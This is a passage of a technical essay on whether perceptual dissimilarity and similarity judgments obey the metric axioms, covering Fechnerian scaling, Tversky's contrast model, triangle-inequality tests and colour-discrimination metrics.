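Dzhafarov and Perry acknowledge that regular minimality is not a mathematical necessity, and it fails in one of the earlier models of Weber's law, in which the noise is 10.5% of the intensity. Suppose the observer answers "same" when two internal values are within 15 of each other. If both stimuli have an intensity of 100, the difference between the internal values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 14.85, so the observer answers "different" on 31.24% of trials.

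If the second intensity drops to 99, the mean difference grows to 1, but the standard deviation shrinks to 14.78. The reduction in noise outweighs the increase in mean difference, so the rate falls to 31.11%. At 98 it is back up to 31.20%. The best match for a first stimulus of 100 is therefore a second stimulus of about 99. By the same reasoning, the best match for a second stimulus of 99 is a first stimulus of about 98, so the matches are not mutual.

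An experimenter would need about a million trials per pair to distinguish 31.24% from 31.11% at two standard errors. In the other model, with logarithmic internal values and constant noise, the best match for 100 is 100 and regular minimality holds. Dzhafarov and Perry (2010) likewise say in *Matching by adjustment* that mutual matching has non-trivial consequences for models that derive answers from noisy internal values.

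Rothkopf's data are inconclusive. In his original table, 84% of people answered "same" both when B followed B and when X followed B, so B had two best matches. The version that Ünlü and colleagues analyse replaces the second figure with 83%. With about 150 answers, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the data are equally compatible with this correction and with a small violation.

Dzhafarov and Perry say they know of no empirical evidence against regular minimality. Dzhafarov and Colonius make a weaker commitment, treating regular minimality as part of the definition of the tables their theory covers. That is enough to build a distance, since anyone can check whether a given table qualifies.

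### Fechnerian scaling

Dzhafarov and Colonius extend Fechner's addition of small differences to stimuli that do not lie on a line. Their method is called Fechnerian scaling or dissimilarity cumulation. They first relabel the table of "different" rates so that best matches share a name, which puts the smallest entry of each row and column on the diagonal. The length of a step from x to y is the rate at which people call x and y different, minus the rate at which they call x and its best match different.

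An invented table for three stimuli is enough to show the method. Its rows are A (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), B (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and C (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). Subtracting the diagonal entry from each row gives the costs:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 |

The next step is to find the cheapest chain in each direction and add the two costs:

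- **A and B:** the direct steps are cheapest both ways, so the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.
- **B and C:** the direct steps are again cheapest, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.
- **A and C:** going directly from A to C costs 0.8, but going through B costs only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. On the way back, the direct step costs 0.7 and the chain through B costs 0.8. The distance is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

These distances form a metric, since 1.3 is less than 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Without the chains, A and C would be 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 apart, and the triangle inequality would fail.

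The method produces a metric for every finite table that satisfies regular minimality. Every step between distinct stimuli has a positive length, so no two of them are at distance zero. Adding the lengths in both directions makes the distance symmetric. The triangle inequality holds because the shortest chain from A to C cannot be longer than the shortest chain from A to B followed by the shortest chain from B to C.

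Subtracting the diagonal entries from the columns instead of the rows changes the individual increments but not the distances. On a round trip from A to C and back, both methods subtract the diagonal entry of each stimulus once for every visit, so the totals agree. Dzhafarov and Colonius prove that, apart from the choice of unit, adding the distances in the two directions is the only way to combine them that always gives this agreement and leaves an already symmetric distance unchanged.

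In Rothkopf's data, the direct step from 6 to 9 has a length of 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83, while the chain through 7 and 8 has a length of 0.19 + 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.62. The shortest way back goes through 7 and has a length of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the direct step. Adding the shortest lengths in both directions gives a distance of 1.35 between 6 and 9, instead of 1.63 with direct steps alone. For most pairs, chains make much less difference. Over all 630 pairs of signals, Ünlü and colleagues report an average distance of 1.405 with chains and 1.435 without them, and the two sets of distances correlate at 0.98.

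### What the distances represent

Fechnerian scaling can produce a metric from a table that breaks several of the metric axioms, but the resulting distances don't show which order of presentation makes a difference easier to notice. If the two entries for every pair were swapped, so that A followed by C received the value of C followed by A, all the distances would stay the same. Two observers with opposite order effects would therefore have identical distances.

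Dzhafarov and Colonius do not regard this as a loss, because they define distance between stimuli in the same position, where order has no meaning. For example, the distance between 4 and 5 is between a 4 and a 5 that are both in the first position. Participants never compare those two, so the distance is inferred from how each relates to the stimuli in the second position.

These distances also can't exceed 2, although Dzhafarov and Colonius remark that probabilities impose no general upper bound on them. The direct step between two stimuli is always one of the available chains, and it adds at most 1 in each direction. Once people call a pair different on almost every trial, the distance hardly grows, however much more different the stimuli become.

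Closely spaced stimuli cause the opposite problem. The earlier observer with constant noise calls identical stimuli different on 30% of trials and stimuli one JND apart different on 40%, so a single step of one JND has a length of 0.10. Two steps of half a JND have lengths of about 0.027 each, or 0.05 together, and ten steps of a tenth of a JND total about 0.01. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches zero, because near the best match the length of a step grows with the square of the difference.

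Dzhafarov and Colonius exclude such cases by assumption, and give the squared difference (x − y)² as an example of a function that does not qualify. But if people's answers follow this signal detection model, the distances depend on how closely the experimenter spaces the stimuli. Ünlü and colleagues allow researchers to transform the probabilities before adding them, but different transformations generally produce different distances.

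Obtaining a metric this way is not evidence that people judge by it, because any table that satisfies regular minimality produces one, even a table of invented numbers. Rothkopf's listeners said only whether two signals were the same. The distance between 6 and 7 is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43, but an experimenter would have to ask people about the size of the differences to find out whether 6 and 9 seem more than twice as far apart as 6 and 7.

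## Whether similarity judgments obey the metric axioms

People can also rate how similar two stimuli seem, which lets researchers compare pairs that nobody would confuse. Question 4 is whether such judgments behave like distances. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) examined the metric axioms and called equal self-similarity "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling". Some of his best-known examples are about countries, which people compare by what they know rather than what they see, so his perceptual experiments matter more here.

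### Self-similarity and symmetry

A metric puts every stimulus at distance zero from itself, so all stimuli should be equally similar to themselves. Tversky's evidence against this comes from errors rather than ratings. In recognition experiments, people sometimes identify an object as a particular other object more often than as itself. Error rates for pairs of identical Morse signals also differ from signal to signal. These results count against a metric only if error rates measure similarity. People asked to rate how similar a circle is to itself would presumably choose the top of the scale, as they would for a square.

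Tversky and Itamar Gati tested symmetry with 21 pairs of countries, each containing one country more prominent than the other. They asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred when comparing the two. In every pair, most people put the prominent country second. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to China" and three preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the pairs' similarity on a 20-point scale, each group in one direction. Average similarity was significantly higher when the prominent country came second. The test statistic implies that the average difference between the two directions was about 0.64 times the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the pairs would have been rated more similar with the prominent country first.

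The experiments with perceptual material gave the same direction:

- **Geometric figures:** two groups of 67 rated 16 pairs. They judged a less regular or simpler figure more similar to a more regular or more complex one than the other way round.
- **Colours, tilted lines and numbers:** Eleanor Rosch fixed one stimulus at the origin of a board and asked people to place the other at a distance that matched how different it felt. They placed an off-red closer to a pure red than they placed a pure red to an off-red.
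- **Block letters:** 32 people saw two letters flashed against visual noise and said whether they were identical. One letter was a standard that they knew in advance. When the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, they wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials, compared with 12.4% when the standard was the smaller letter.

Tversky included the letters, which nobody had to name, to rule out the common explanation that people prefer some names over others. But the noise allows another explanation. If it hides strokes more often than it creates them, an F could pass for a damaged E more easily than an E could pass for an F.

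He wrote that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others, and he did not conclude that researchers should abandon it.

*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) offers a way to look for asymmetry without ratings, using an index of how far a set of judgments meets conditions that symmetry requires. One simple condition involves three stimuli. Suppose someone says that A is more like B than like C, that B is more like C than like A, and that C is more like A than like B. With a symmetric distance, AB would be shorter than AC, BC shorter than AB, and AC shorter than BC, which is impossible.

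### The contrast model

Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. If A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b in his contrast model is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that a and b share, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. In the statement "a is like b", people focus on a, so a's distinctive features should count for more than b's (α > β).

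If the features of letters are their strokes, each with a salience of 1, then E has four features and F has three, all of which E shares. With θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. E's similarity to itself is 4, and F's is 3. So similarity in this model need not be symmetric, and objects need not be equally similar to themselves. But a feature model can also produce a metric. If θ = 0 and α = β = 1, the dissimilarity −S(a, b) is the total salience of the features that the two objects don't share, which is a metric as long as no two objects have exactly the same features.

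The model can also predict ratings. In one study, 48 people rated the similarity of pairs drawn from 12 vehicles, and another 40 listed the vehicles' features. A combination of shared and distinctive features, weighted by how many people listed them, correlated with the ratings at 0.87. A spatial model might fit the same ratings equally well, so stronger tests use cases where the two kinds of model make different predictions.

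One such prediction is that adding the same feature to both objects makes them more similar. *Comparison of the geometric and the contrast models of similarity* tested this with pictures shown for 100 to 150 milliseconds. When two pictures were different, adding a component such as glasses to both made people more likely to call them the same by mistake, while adding it to only one made them less likely to do so. Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, likewise found that adding a dimension on which both figures had the same value increased their judged similarity.

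The first of these papers calls the pattern incompatible with any geometric model. That is too strong, because no metric axiom prevents two faces with glasses from being closer together than the same faces without them. The pattern does rule out distances that depend only on the differences between coordinates, such as ℓp distances. Adding the same values to the same pixels of two images leaves their difference, and therefore their ℓp distance, unchanged.

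### Asymmetry from a symmetric distance

Several replies keep a symmetric distance and attribute asymmetric judgments to other factors. Carol Krumhansl's distance-density model (1978) assumes that people make finer distinctions where many stimuli lie close together. The judged dissimilarity of x to y is then dist(x, y) + u·h(x) + v·h(y), where h is the density of stimuli around a point and u and v are weights. If u is larger than v and a prototype lies in a denser region than a variant, the variant is judged more similar to the prototype than the prototype is to the variant. The dissimilarity of x to itself is (u + v)·h(x), which varies between stimuli.

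Robert Nosofsky argued in *Stimulus Bias, Asymmetric Similarity, and Classification* (1991) that many asymmetries in similarity judgments come from biases associated with individual stimuli. Some items may be easier to remember or may attract more responses, whatever people compare them with. The underlying similarity could then be symmetric, with a bias for each stimulus added to it.

The contrast model is mathematically very close to this. If the salience of features adds up, f(A − B) equals f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the formula becomes

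S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A) − β·f(B).

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on only one object. So the contrast model is itself a symmetric similarity with a bias for each object. Experiments that show only asymmetry can't distinguish it from Nosofsky's account. The two differ mainly in whether the bias is part of similarity.

Both accounts make the testable prediction that the directions of asymmetry across many pairs fit a single ranking, because each direction depends on which object has the greater bias. Tversky proposed ranking Rothkopf's Morse signals by length. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first. They did so more often when the longer signal came first in 181, and the other 38 were ties. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points.

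The four digits in the earlier table fit this less well. Length increases from 6 to 9, and people called neighbouring digits different less often when the shorter one came first. But for 6 and 8 the direction reverses, by 16 percentage points. A single ranking would have to put 6 before 7, 7 before 8, and 8 before 6, which is impossible. The digits 7, 8 and 9 produce the same contradiction. The differences between neighbours are each less than two standard errors, so these few digits can't refute the shared prediction. Analysing all 36 signals could test it.

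### Why ratings cannot test the triangle inequality alone

During the Cold War, Tversky gave an example against the triangle inequality, based on William James. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba resembles Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia seem very different. He cautioned that such cases "do not necessarily refute" the axiom.

The reason is that ratings usually lack a fixed zero. Suppose people rate similarity out of 20, giving Jamaica and Cuba 14, Cuba and Russia 13, and Jamaica and Russia 3. Subtracting each rating from 20 gives dissimilarities of 6, 7 and 17, which break the triangle inequality because 17 is more than 6 + 7. Subtracting from 25 instead gives 11, 12 and 22, which satisfy it because 22 is less than 11 + 12.

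Both conversions keep the order of the pairs and the sizes of the gaps between them. Adding a constant c to every distance between different stimuli, while leaving identical stimuli at zero, adds 2c to the two-step route but only c to the direct one. A large enough constant therefore makes the triangle inequality hold for any finite set of symmetric ratings, so some metric always fits them up to a constant. The same freedom allowed the 0–1–2 metric to describe every tolerance relation. To test the triangle inequality, a researcher has to combine it with another assumption that either fixes the scale's zero point or doesn't need one.

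### The corner test

Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, combined it with segmental additivity, the assumption that distances along a straight line add up. An invented example shows how the combination works. Suppose drawings of house plants vary in leaf length and pot width, each with values 0, 1 and 2, and consider four plants:

- the start, with both values at 0;
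- the corner, with leaf length 2 and pot width 0;
- the centre, with both values at 1;
- the end, with both values at 2.

Additivity implies that the distance from start to end equals the sum of the two steps through the centre, and the triangle inequality implies that it is no greater than the sum of the two steps through the corner. The steps through the centre therefore cannot both be larger than the steps through the corner. If people judge that they are, at least one of the two assumptions is false. The test uses only the order of the judged differences, so adding a constant to them cannot remove a violation.

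Tversky and Gati expected it to fail for separable dimensions, which people can attend to one at a time. Each step through the corner keeps one value exactly the same, and they thought this match would make the two objects seem especially similar. Pairs that differ on both dimensions would then seem further apart than the two assumptions allow. They studied this with two-dimensional stimuli, including house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) describes the data as inconsistent with the usual geometric representations, which assume additive segments.

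Integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a single colour patch, are hard to attend to separately. In *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, Hyman and Well compared judgments of single patches with judgments of cards on which each colour dimension varied in a separate part. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance suited the single patches. For perceptually distinct dimensions, their results favoured city-block distance, which adds together the differences on the two dimensions.

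This difference matters for the corner test. In the plant example, Euclidean distance makes each centre step 1.41 and each corner step 2, so even a fairly strong extra effect of a shared value would leave the corner steps longer. With city-block distance, all four steps are 2. Separable dimensions are therefore already at the limit of what the two assumptions allow, and even a slight extra effect of a shared value would violate them.

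### Whether additivity or the triangle inequality fails

A failed corner test does not show which assumption is wrong. The table compares two distance functions that fail the test with Euclidean distance, which passes. The first function is (√x + √y)² and the second is √x + √y, where x and y are the differences on the two dimensions.

| Pair of plants | Euclidean | (√x + √y)² | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
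| Start and corner | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Corner and end | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Start and centre | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Centre and end | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Start and end | 2.83 | 8 | 2.83 |

If two stimuli differ by x on one dimension and y on another, the distance between them could be modelled as (√x + √y)² or as √x + √y. Under the first function, distances add along a straight line. The distance from (0, 0) to (2, 2) is 8, and each half of that line is 4. But the triangle inequality fails, because the route through (2, 0) has a total length of only 4. Under the second function, the triangle inequality holds everywhere, but distances do not add along a straight line, because each half of the same line is 2 and the whole is about 2.83. The first function is the square of the second, so both put all pairs of stimuli in the same order. An experiment that records only which of two differences looks larger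 therefore cannot distinguish the two functions.

Jäkel and colleagues prefer to give up additivity. They start from Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, which says that similarity falls exponentially with distance, and represent each stimulus by its similarity to all others. This representation has a natural metric. For stimuli on a line with similarity e^(−|x − y|), the distance between x and y is √(2 − 2e^(−|x − y|)). The points 0 and 1 are then 1.12 apart, as are 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 are only 1.32 apart, where additivity would require 2.25. No two stimuli can be more than about 1.41 apart. Jäkel and colleagues find this limit psychologically appealing, and very different things do tend to seem just "very different".

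Some independent evidence supports them. Gati and Tversky found, in judgments by 244 students, that dissimilarities along qualitative attributes did not behave like simple differences between values on a scale. Colour judgments show diminishing returns, which also violate additivity. If additivity fails along a single dimension, where no corner is involved, the corner test no longer gives a reason to reject the triangle inequality. This makes the metric reading the simpler one for perceptual material, though it doesn't prove that the inequality holds.

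### A direct test of similarity ratings

Shepard's law can also supply the missing zero. If similarity is e^(−distance), adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C).

*The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* (Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues, 2017) tested this multiplicative form with 431 people recruited online. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of items from 1 to 9, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs came from either 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other items, such as razor, knife and fork, chosen so that two pairs in each triplet should seem similar and the third should not. All the items were concepts, so the experiment bears only indirectly on perception.

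After excluding people who used the scale in extreme ways, the researchers counted how many of the remaining 191 or 197 participants gave ratings that broke the inequality for each triplet. The chance rate was 25%, the share of all possible combinations of three ratings that break the inequality. Four of the country triplets and ten of the general-item triplets significantly exceeded this rate. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of participants broke the inequality. When the researchers repeated the analysis without ratings so low that they made a violation impossible, the count for general items rose to 14 of 21, but the count for countries fell to three of 19, which was no longer significantly more than chance.

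Yearsley and colleagues describe 25% as a conservative estimate of random error, but it is the rate for people who answer at random, and a participant with real opinions could violate the inequality more often. If someone's true similarities lie exactly at the limit, with Sim(A, C) equal to the product of the other two, small rating errors would break the inequality about half the time, even though the underlying distances obey it. Only two of the 40 triplets exceeded 50% in the main analysis, razor, knife and fork (59.4%) and feather, fur and bear (54.3%). Only the first is more than two standard errors above half, and one such result among 40 is not surprising. The evidence for violations is therefore weaker than the counts suggest.

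The result also depends on Shepard's exponential law. Ratings of 7, 7 and 4 become similarities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.375. Under the exponential law, the distances are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.98, which violate the triangle inequality. If similarity instead follows a Gaussian curve, e^(−distance²), the distances are 0.54, 0.54 and 0.99, which satisfy it. Yearsley and colleagues reject the Gaussian for their materials because earlier work supports it mainly for highly confusable stimuli after long training. The Gaussian may therefore be the better choice for barely different images, in which case these same ratings would satisfy the triangle inequality.

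Their own explanation uses a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, which represents concepts as directions or larger subspaces in a vector space. In a simplified version, Russia points along an axis for communism and Jamaica along a perpendicular one for the Caribbean, with Cuba halfway between them. Similarity is the squared cosine of the angle, so it is 0.5 for each neighbouring pair and 0 for Jamaica and Russia, which is less than 0.25, the product of the two neighbouring similarities. The angles themselves, 45°, 45° and 90°, still obey the triangle inequality, so in this simple case the model keeps a metric and changes how similarity depends on it.

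### When the basis of comparison changes

The contrast model cannot explain the Jamaica example as a violation of the triangle inequality if the salience of features is additive and dissimilarity is K − S(a, b), where the constant K is large enough that no object has a negative dissimilarity to itself. Any feature that a has and c lacks is either missing from b or present in b and missing from c, so f(A − C) ≤ f(A − B) + f(B − C). The same argument applies to features that c has and a lacks. For shared features, f(A ∩ B) + f(B ∩ C) ≤ f(B) + f(A ∩ C), because only features that all three objects have are counted twice on the left. The dissimilarities from a to b and from b to c therefore add up to at least K − θ·f(B) more than the dissimilarity from a to c, and K − θ·f(B) is b's dissimilarity to itself, which is not negative.

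With fixed features and weights, the contrast model obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose Jamaica has the feature "Caribbean", Russia has "communist" and Cuba has both, with all weights and saliences equal to 1. Setting Cuba's dissimilarity to itself at zero requires K = 2. Cuba's dissimilarity to each of the other two countries is then 2, and the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia is 4, the maximum the triangle inequality allows. Yearsley and colleagues mention a study that derived similarities from lists of features and found violations in at most 0.13% of cases. They also note that the contrast model needs suitable parameter settings to accommodate violations.

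The obvious way to get a violation is to let the weights change from pair to pair. People may think of geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba and of politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. Krumhansl similarly suggested that people judge similarity within the dimensions that two objects share. Yearsley and colleagues object that her model doesn't specify when this happens or which dimensions matter. Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner argued more generally in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that the comparison itself helps determine the respects in which people compare things. If so, the three judgments about Jamaica, Cuba and Russia use three different measures, and the inconsistency between them doesn't show whether each measure is a metric.

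Tversky showed that the set of alternatives can have such an effect. He asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria:

| Alternatives | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary and Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary and Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. They chose Sweden more often than Hungary when the third option was Poland, but Hungary more often than Sweden when it was Norway. He explained the reversal by suggesting that people sort the countries into pairs. They pair Poland with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but when Norway replaces Poland they pair it with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

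Much of the shift in this example could come from vote splitting. Communist Hungary and Poland together received 51% in the first set, and Hungary alone received 60% in the second. The Scandinavian share fell only from 49% to 40%. But Tversky reports that the effect also appeared when people ranked all the alternatives, where votes cannot be split. He found a similar reversal with drawings of faces, in which a neutral face seemed more similar to a frowning face or to a smiling one depending on which third face people saw. A single fixed distance cannot produce such reversals, unless it is allowed to change with context.

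Judgments also depend on whether people are asked about similarity or difference. In the same paper, 67% of one group judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanys more different from each other than Ceylon and Nepal. If both groups used the same distance, the two percentages should add up to about 100. Tversky explains that people give shared features more weight when they look for similarity. The problem is small for ordinary ratings, since similarity and difference ratings for 21 pairs of countries had a correlation of −0.98.

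### Nearest neighbours

Another test is to count how many stimuli have the same nearest neighbour. On a flat map without ties, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others. Seen from that point, any two of the others must lie more than 60° apart, or one would be closer to the other than to their shared neighbour, and six such angles don't fit into 360°. Judgments that make one item the nearest neighbour of many more than five others therefore cannot come from distances on a flat map.

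Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, turned this idea into a statistic called centrality. Each item has a count, the number of other items that have it as their nearest neighbour, and centrality is the average of the squared counts. For points scattered at random along a line, the count is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the expected centrality is 1.5. The value rises towards 2 for random samples from spaces of more dimensions. By contrast, if people find each of 20 fruits closest to the general word "fruit", that word has a count of 20, one fruit has a count of 1 and the others have 0, so the centrality of the 21 items is 401/21 ≈ 19.

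Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson applied this analysis to 100 data sets in *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces* (1986). Most perceptual sets stayed within the limit expected for points sampled from a Euclidean space, but many conceptual sets exceeded it. The largest discrepancies came from sets that included a focal item, such as the name of the category to which the others belonged.

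The comparison supports spatial models for perceptual material, but it tests more than the metric axioms. If "fruit" is at distance 1 from every fruit, and all fruits are at distance 2 from one another, the distances form a metric with the highest possible centrality. Even Euclidean distance allows this pattern in enough dimensions. If each of the 20 fruits lies one unit from "fruit" along a separate dimension, any two fruits are about 1.41 apart. High centrality therefore rules out low-dimensional spaces and random samples from smooth distributions, but it doesn't show that people's judgments violate any axiom.

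### Keeping part of the geometry

A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction but obeys the triangle inequality. Walking times in hilly country are an example, since going up takes longer than coming down but a detour is never faster than the quickest route. Without its term for shared features, the contrast model gives a quasimetric, α·f(A − B) + β·f(B − A). This drops only the symmetry requirement, provided that different objects have different features and both weights are positive. Restoring the term for shared features also drops the requirement of equal self-similarity. Krumhansl's model drops both requirements too, and likewise keeps the triangle inequality, because passing through a third stimulus only adds another positive density term.

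Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo take a more abstract approach in *Enriched Category as a Model of Qualia Structure Based on Similarity Judgements* (2022). A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and an enriched category can replace the arrows with quantities such as degrees of dissimilarity. When the quantities are distances, each object must be at distance zero from itself and the triangle inequality must hold, but distances need not be symmetric and different objects can be at distance zero. Tsuchiya and his colleagues use the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory, to characterise an experience by its relations to all other experiences. Goodman's criterion for sameness of appearance is similar, but it uses matching instead of graded dissimilarity.

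This framework would accommodate the asymmetries in ratings, but clear violations of the triangle inequality would still be a problem for it. If its quantities are similarities between 0 and 1 that combine by multiplication, its central condition is the inequality that Yearsley and colleagues tested.

Defining a perturbation set with an asymmetric distance requires choosing a direction of measurement. Suppose an alteration adds one visible feature to an image, and α = 1 and β = 0.5. The distance from the altered image to the original is then 1, but the distance from the original to the altered image is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.75, the altered image belongs to the set only if one measures from the original. An ℓp norm gives the same distance in both directions, so the choice does not matter.

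## Whether small colour differences add up to large ones

Fechner proposed measuring a large difference by counting the just-noticeable differences (JNDs) it contains. This is practical because threshold experiments supply all the data, so nobody has to judge the large difference itself. Fechnerian scaling of same–different tables also adds up small steps.

The proposal combines two claims. The first, which the corner test also assumed, is that the parts of a perceived difference add up to the whole (additivity). The second is that the number of JNDs in each part determines how much that part contributes. The first can be true even if the second is false. Colour scientists have tested both more thoroughly than anyone else, because industry needs formulas for colour differences of every size.

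### From a line to a colour space

A scale of intensities has only one direct route from 100 to 200. Colours vary in three dimensions, so many routes lead from one colour to another, and they can contain different numbers of JNDs. Hermann von Helmholtz extended Fechner's idea to colour in the 1890s, and Erwin Schrödinger revised the proposal in 1920. Both treated colours as points in a Riemannian space, where a rule gives the length of every very small step and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path, or geodesic.

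Thresholds can supply a rule for measuring small colour changes. Among colours of equal luminance, those one JND away from a given colour form a closed curve around it. Suppose the curve is an ellipse that extends 1 unit from its centre along its short axis and 3 units along its long axis. A small change of u units along the short axis and v units along the long axis then has a length of √(u² + (v/3)²) JNDs. A change of 0.3 units is 0.3 JNDs long along the short axis but only 0.1 along the long axis. The formula is Pythagoras's theorem with one axis rescaled, which is why researchers call a space with elliptical thresholds locally Euclidean. A diamond-shaped curve would imply city-block distance instead.

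The ellipses can vary across the chart, so the shortest path may look curved on it. For example, a straight route of 10 units through a region where the JND is 1 unit contains 10 JNDs. A detour of 14 units through a region where the JND is 2 units contains only 7, so it is shorter when measured in JNDs.

Helmholtz derived his step lengths from Weber's law. According to Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, neither his rule nor the theoretical ones that followed agreed with later experiments. For measurements published in 1942, David MacAdam had observers adjust mixtures of lights to match a reference colour, then plotted the spread of their settings in different directions. The resulting MacAdam ellipses vary in size, elongation and orientation across the chart. They show the standard deviation of matches, not thresholds,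 so using them as a map of JNDs means assuming that the two are proportional.

### Mapping the thresholds in one plane

MacAdam needed about 25,000 adjustments for a limited number of reference colours. A complete map is much harder, even in a plane, because both the reference and the comparison colour can vary in two dimensions. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues reduced the work in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (2026) by assuming that discrimination changes smoothly from one colour to the next.

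In each trial, one of eight participants, two of whom were experimenters, saw three rounded objects on a screen for one second. Two objects had the same colour, and the participant had to pick the third. All the colours came from a single plane of equal luminance. The researchers set the threshold at 66.7% correct, halfway between guessing (33.3%) and perfect performance.

Each person completed about 6,000 trials used to fit a model. The first 900 covered the plane fairly evenly, and an algorithm chose most of the others to be as informative as possible about thresholds. Another 6,000 trials, mixed in with these, provided a separate check by measuring each person's threshold in one direction from each of 25 reference colours, with 240 trials per colour.

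The model extends signal detection theory to two dimensions. Each colour produces an internal value that varies around the colour's position in the plane with Gaussian noise. The model observer treats the two closest values as the matching pair and picks the third as the odd one out. The amount and direction of the noise can differ between colours but must change smoothly across the plane.

Thresholds were smallest near the grey to which the participants' eyes had adapted, and they grew with distance from it. The long axes of the ellipses tended to point towards the grey. The model predicted the held-out thresholds well, with correlations between predicted and measured thresholds ranging from 0.73 to 0.96 across participants (mean 0.84). When the researchers simulated answers from a known version of the model and repeated the analysis, the correlation was 0.86, so even a correct model could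 do little better with this amount of data. The fitted model slightly overestimated low thresholds and underestimated high ones.

Hong and colleagues conclude that their measurements establish a locally Euclidean metric for threshold-level differences. Part of this result comes from their model, because Gaussian noise produces almost exactly elliptical contours. The held-out trials check the model's assumptions, because the researchers calculated those thresholds without assuming smoothness or elliptical contours. If thresholds changed abruptly between neighbouring colours, for example, a smooth model would have predicted many of them wrongly.

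The check tests the shape of the contours less completely. Each held-out colour had a threshold measured in only one direction, so no full contour could be compared with its ellipse, and slightly flattened sides could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also changed their preregistered smoothness setting after comparing how well different settings predicted the data, including the held-out thresholds. This makes the check somewhat less independent, although adjusting the smoothness alone could hardly produce agreement across 200 thresholds.

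### Steps larger than a threshold

Koenderink and colleagues mapped larger differences in three dimensions. They used 35 reference colours from across the RGB cube, the set of colours a screen can make from red, green and blue light. Eight observers, including the four authors, adjusted a disc inside a ring of the reference colour until the two looked notably different in quality. They did this in 14 directions from each reference colour. The steps are about ten times as large as thresholds.

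The regions inside these steps were close to ellipsoids, with typical deviations of about 10%. Observers disagreed about how large a difference counted as "notably different", and their median region sizes varied by a factor of about four. But they largely agreed on where the regions were larger or smaller, with a median rank correlation of 0.82 between observers. After the researchers rescaled each person's results, the ellipsoids varied smoothly through the cube. When they left out one location and predicted its ellipsoid from the others, the error was usually smaller than the difference between an observer and the group.

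They estimate that the cube has room for 1,000 to 2,000 such regions. Earlier counts of discriminable colours run into the millions. These figures are compatible because a region ten times as long in each of three dimensions has 1,000 times the volume.

Finding similar ellipsoids at two scales would not show that small differences add up. Suppose people stop adjusting when the perceived difference reaches some fixed size. Whether perceived difference is the number of JNDs or the square root of that number, they would stop at the same number of JNDs in every direction, so both rules produce the same shapes. Koenderink and colleagues suggest that adding up their local distances along shortest paths could "to some extent" give larger differences, but they did not test this.

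### The same thresholds with different magnitudes

Fechner's second claim, that JNDs measure the size of a sensation, is doubtful even along a single dimension. Different combinations of encoding and noise can produce the same thresholds, but the perceived size of a difference might depend only on the encoding. Jingyang Zhou, Lyndon Duong and Eero Simoncelli have developed a general account of how perceived size can differ from what thresholds would predict.

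The table compares the two earlier models of Weber's law with a third, in which the mean internal value is √I. The JND is roughly proportional to the noise divided by the rate at which the mean grows with intensity. In the third model, that rate is 1/(2√I), so if the noise is proportional to √I, the JND is proportional to I, which is Weber's law.

| Mean internal value | Noise | Change from 100 to 200 | Change from 200 to 400 |
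|---|---|---|---|
| log I | constant | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| √I | proportional to √I | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| I | proportional to I | 100 | 200 |

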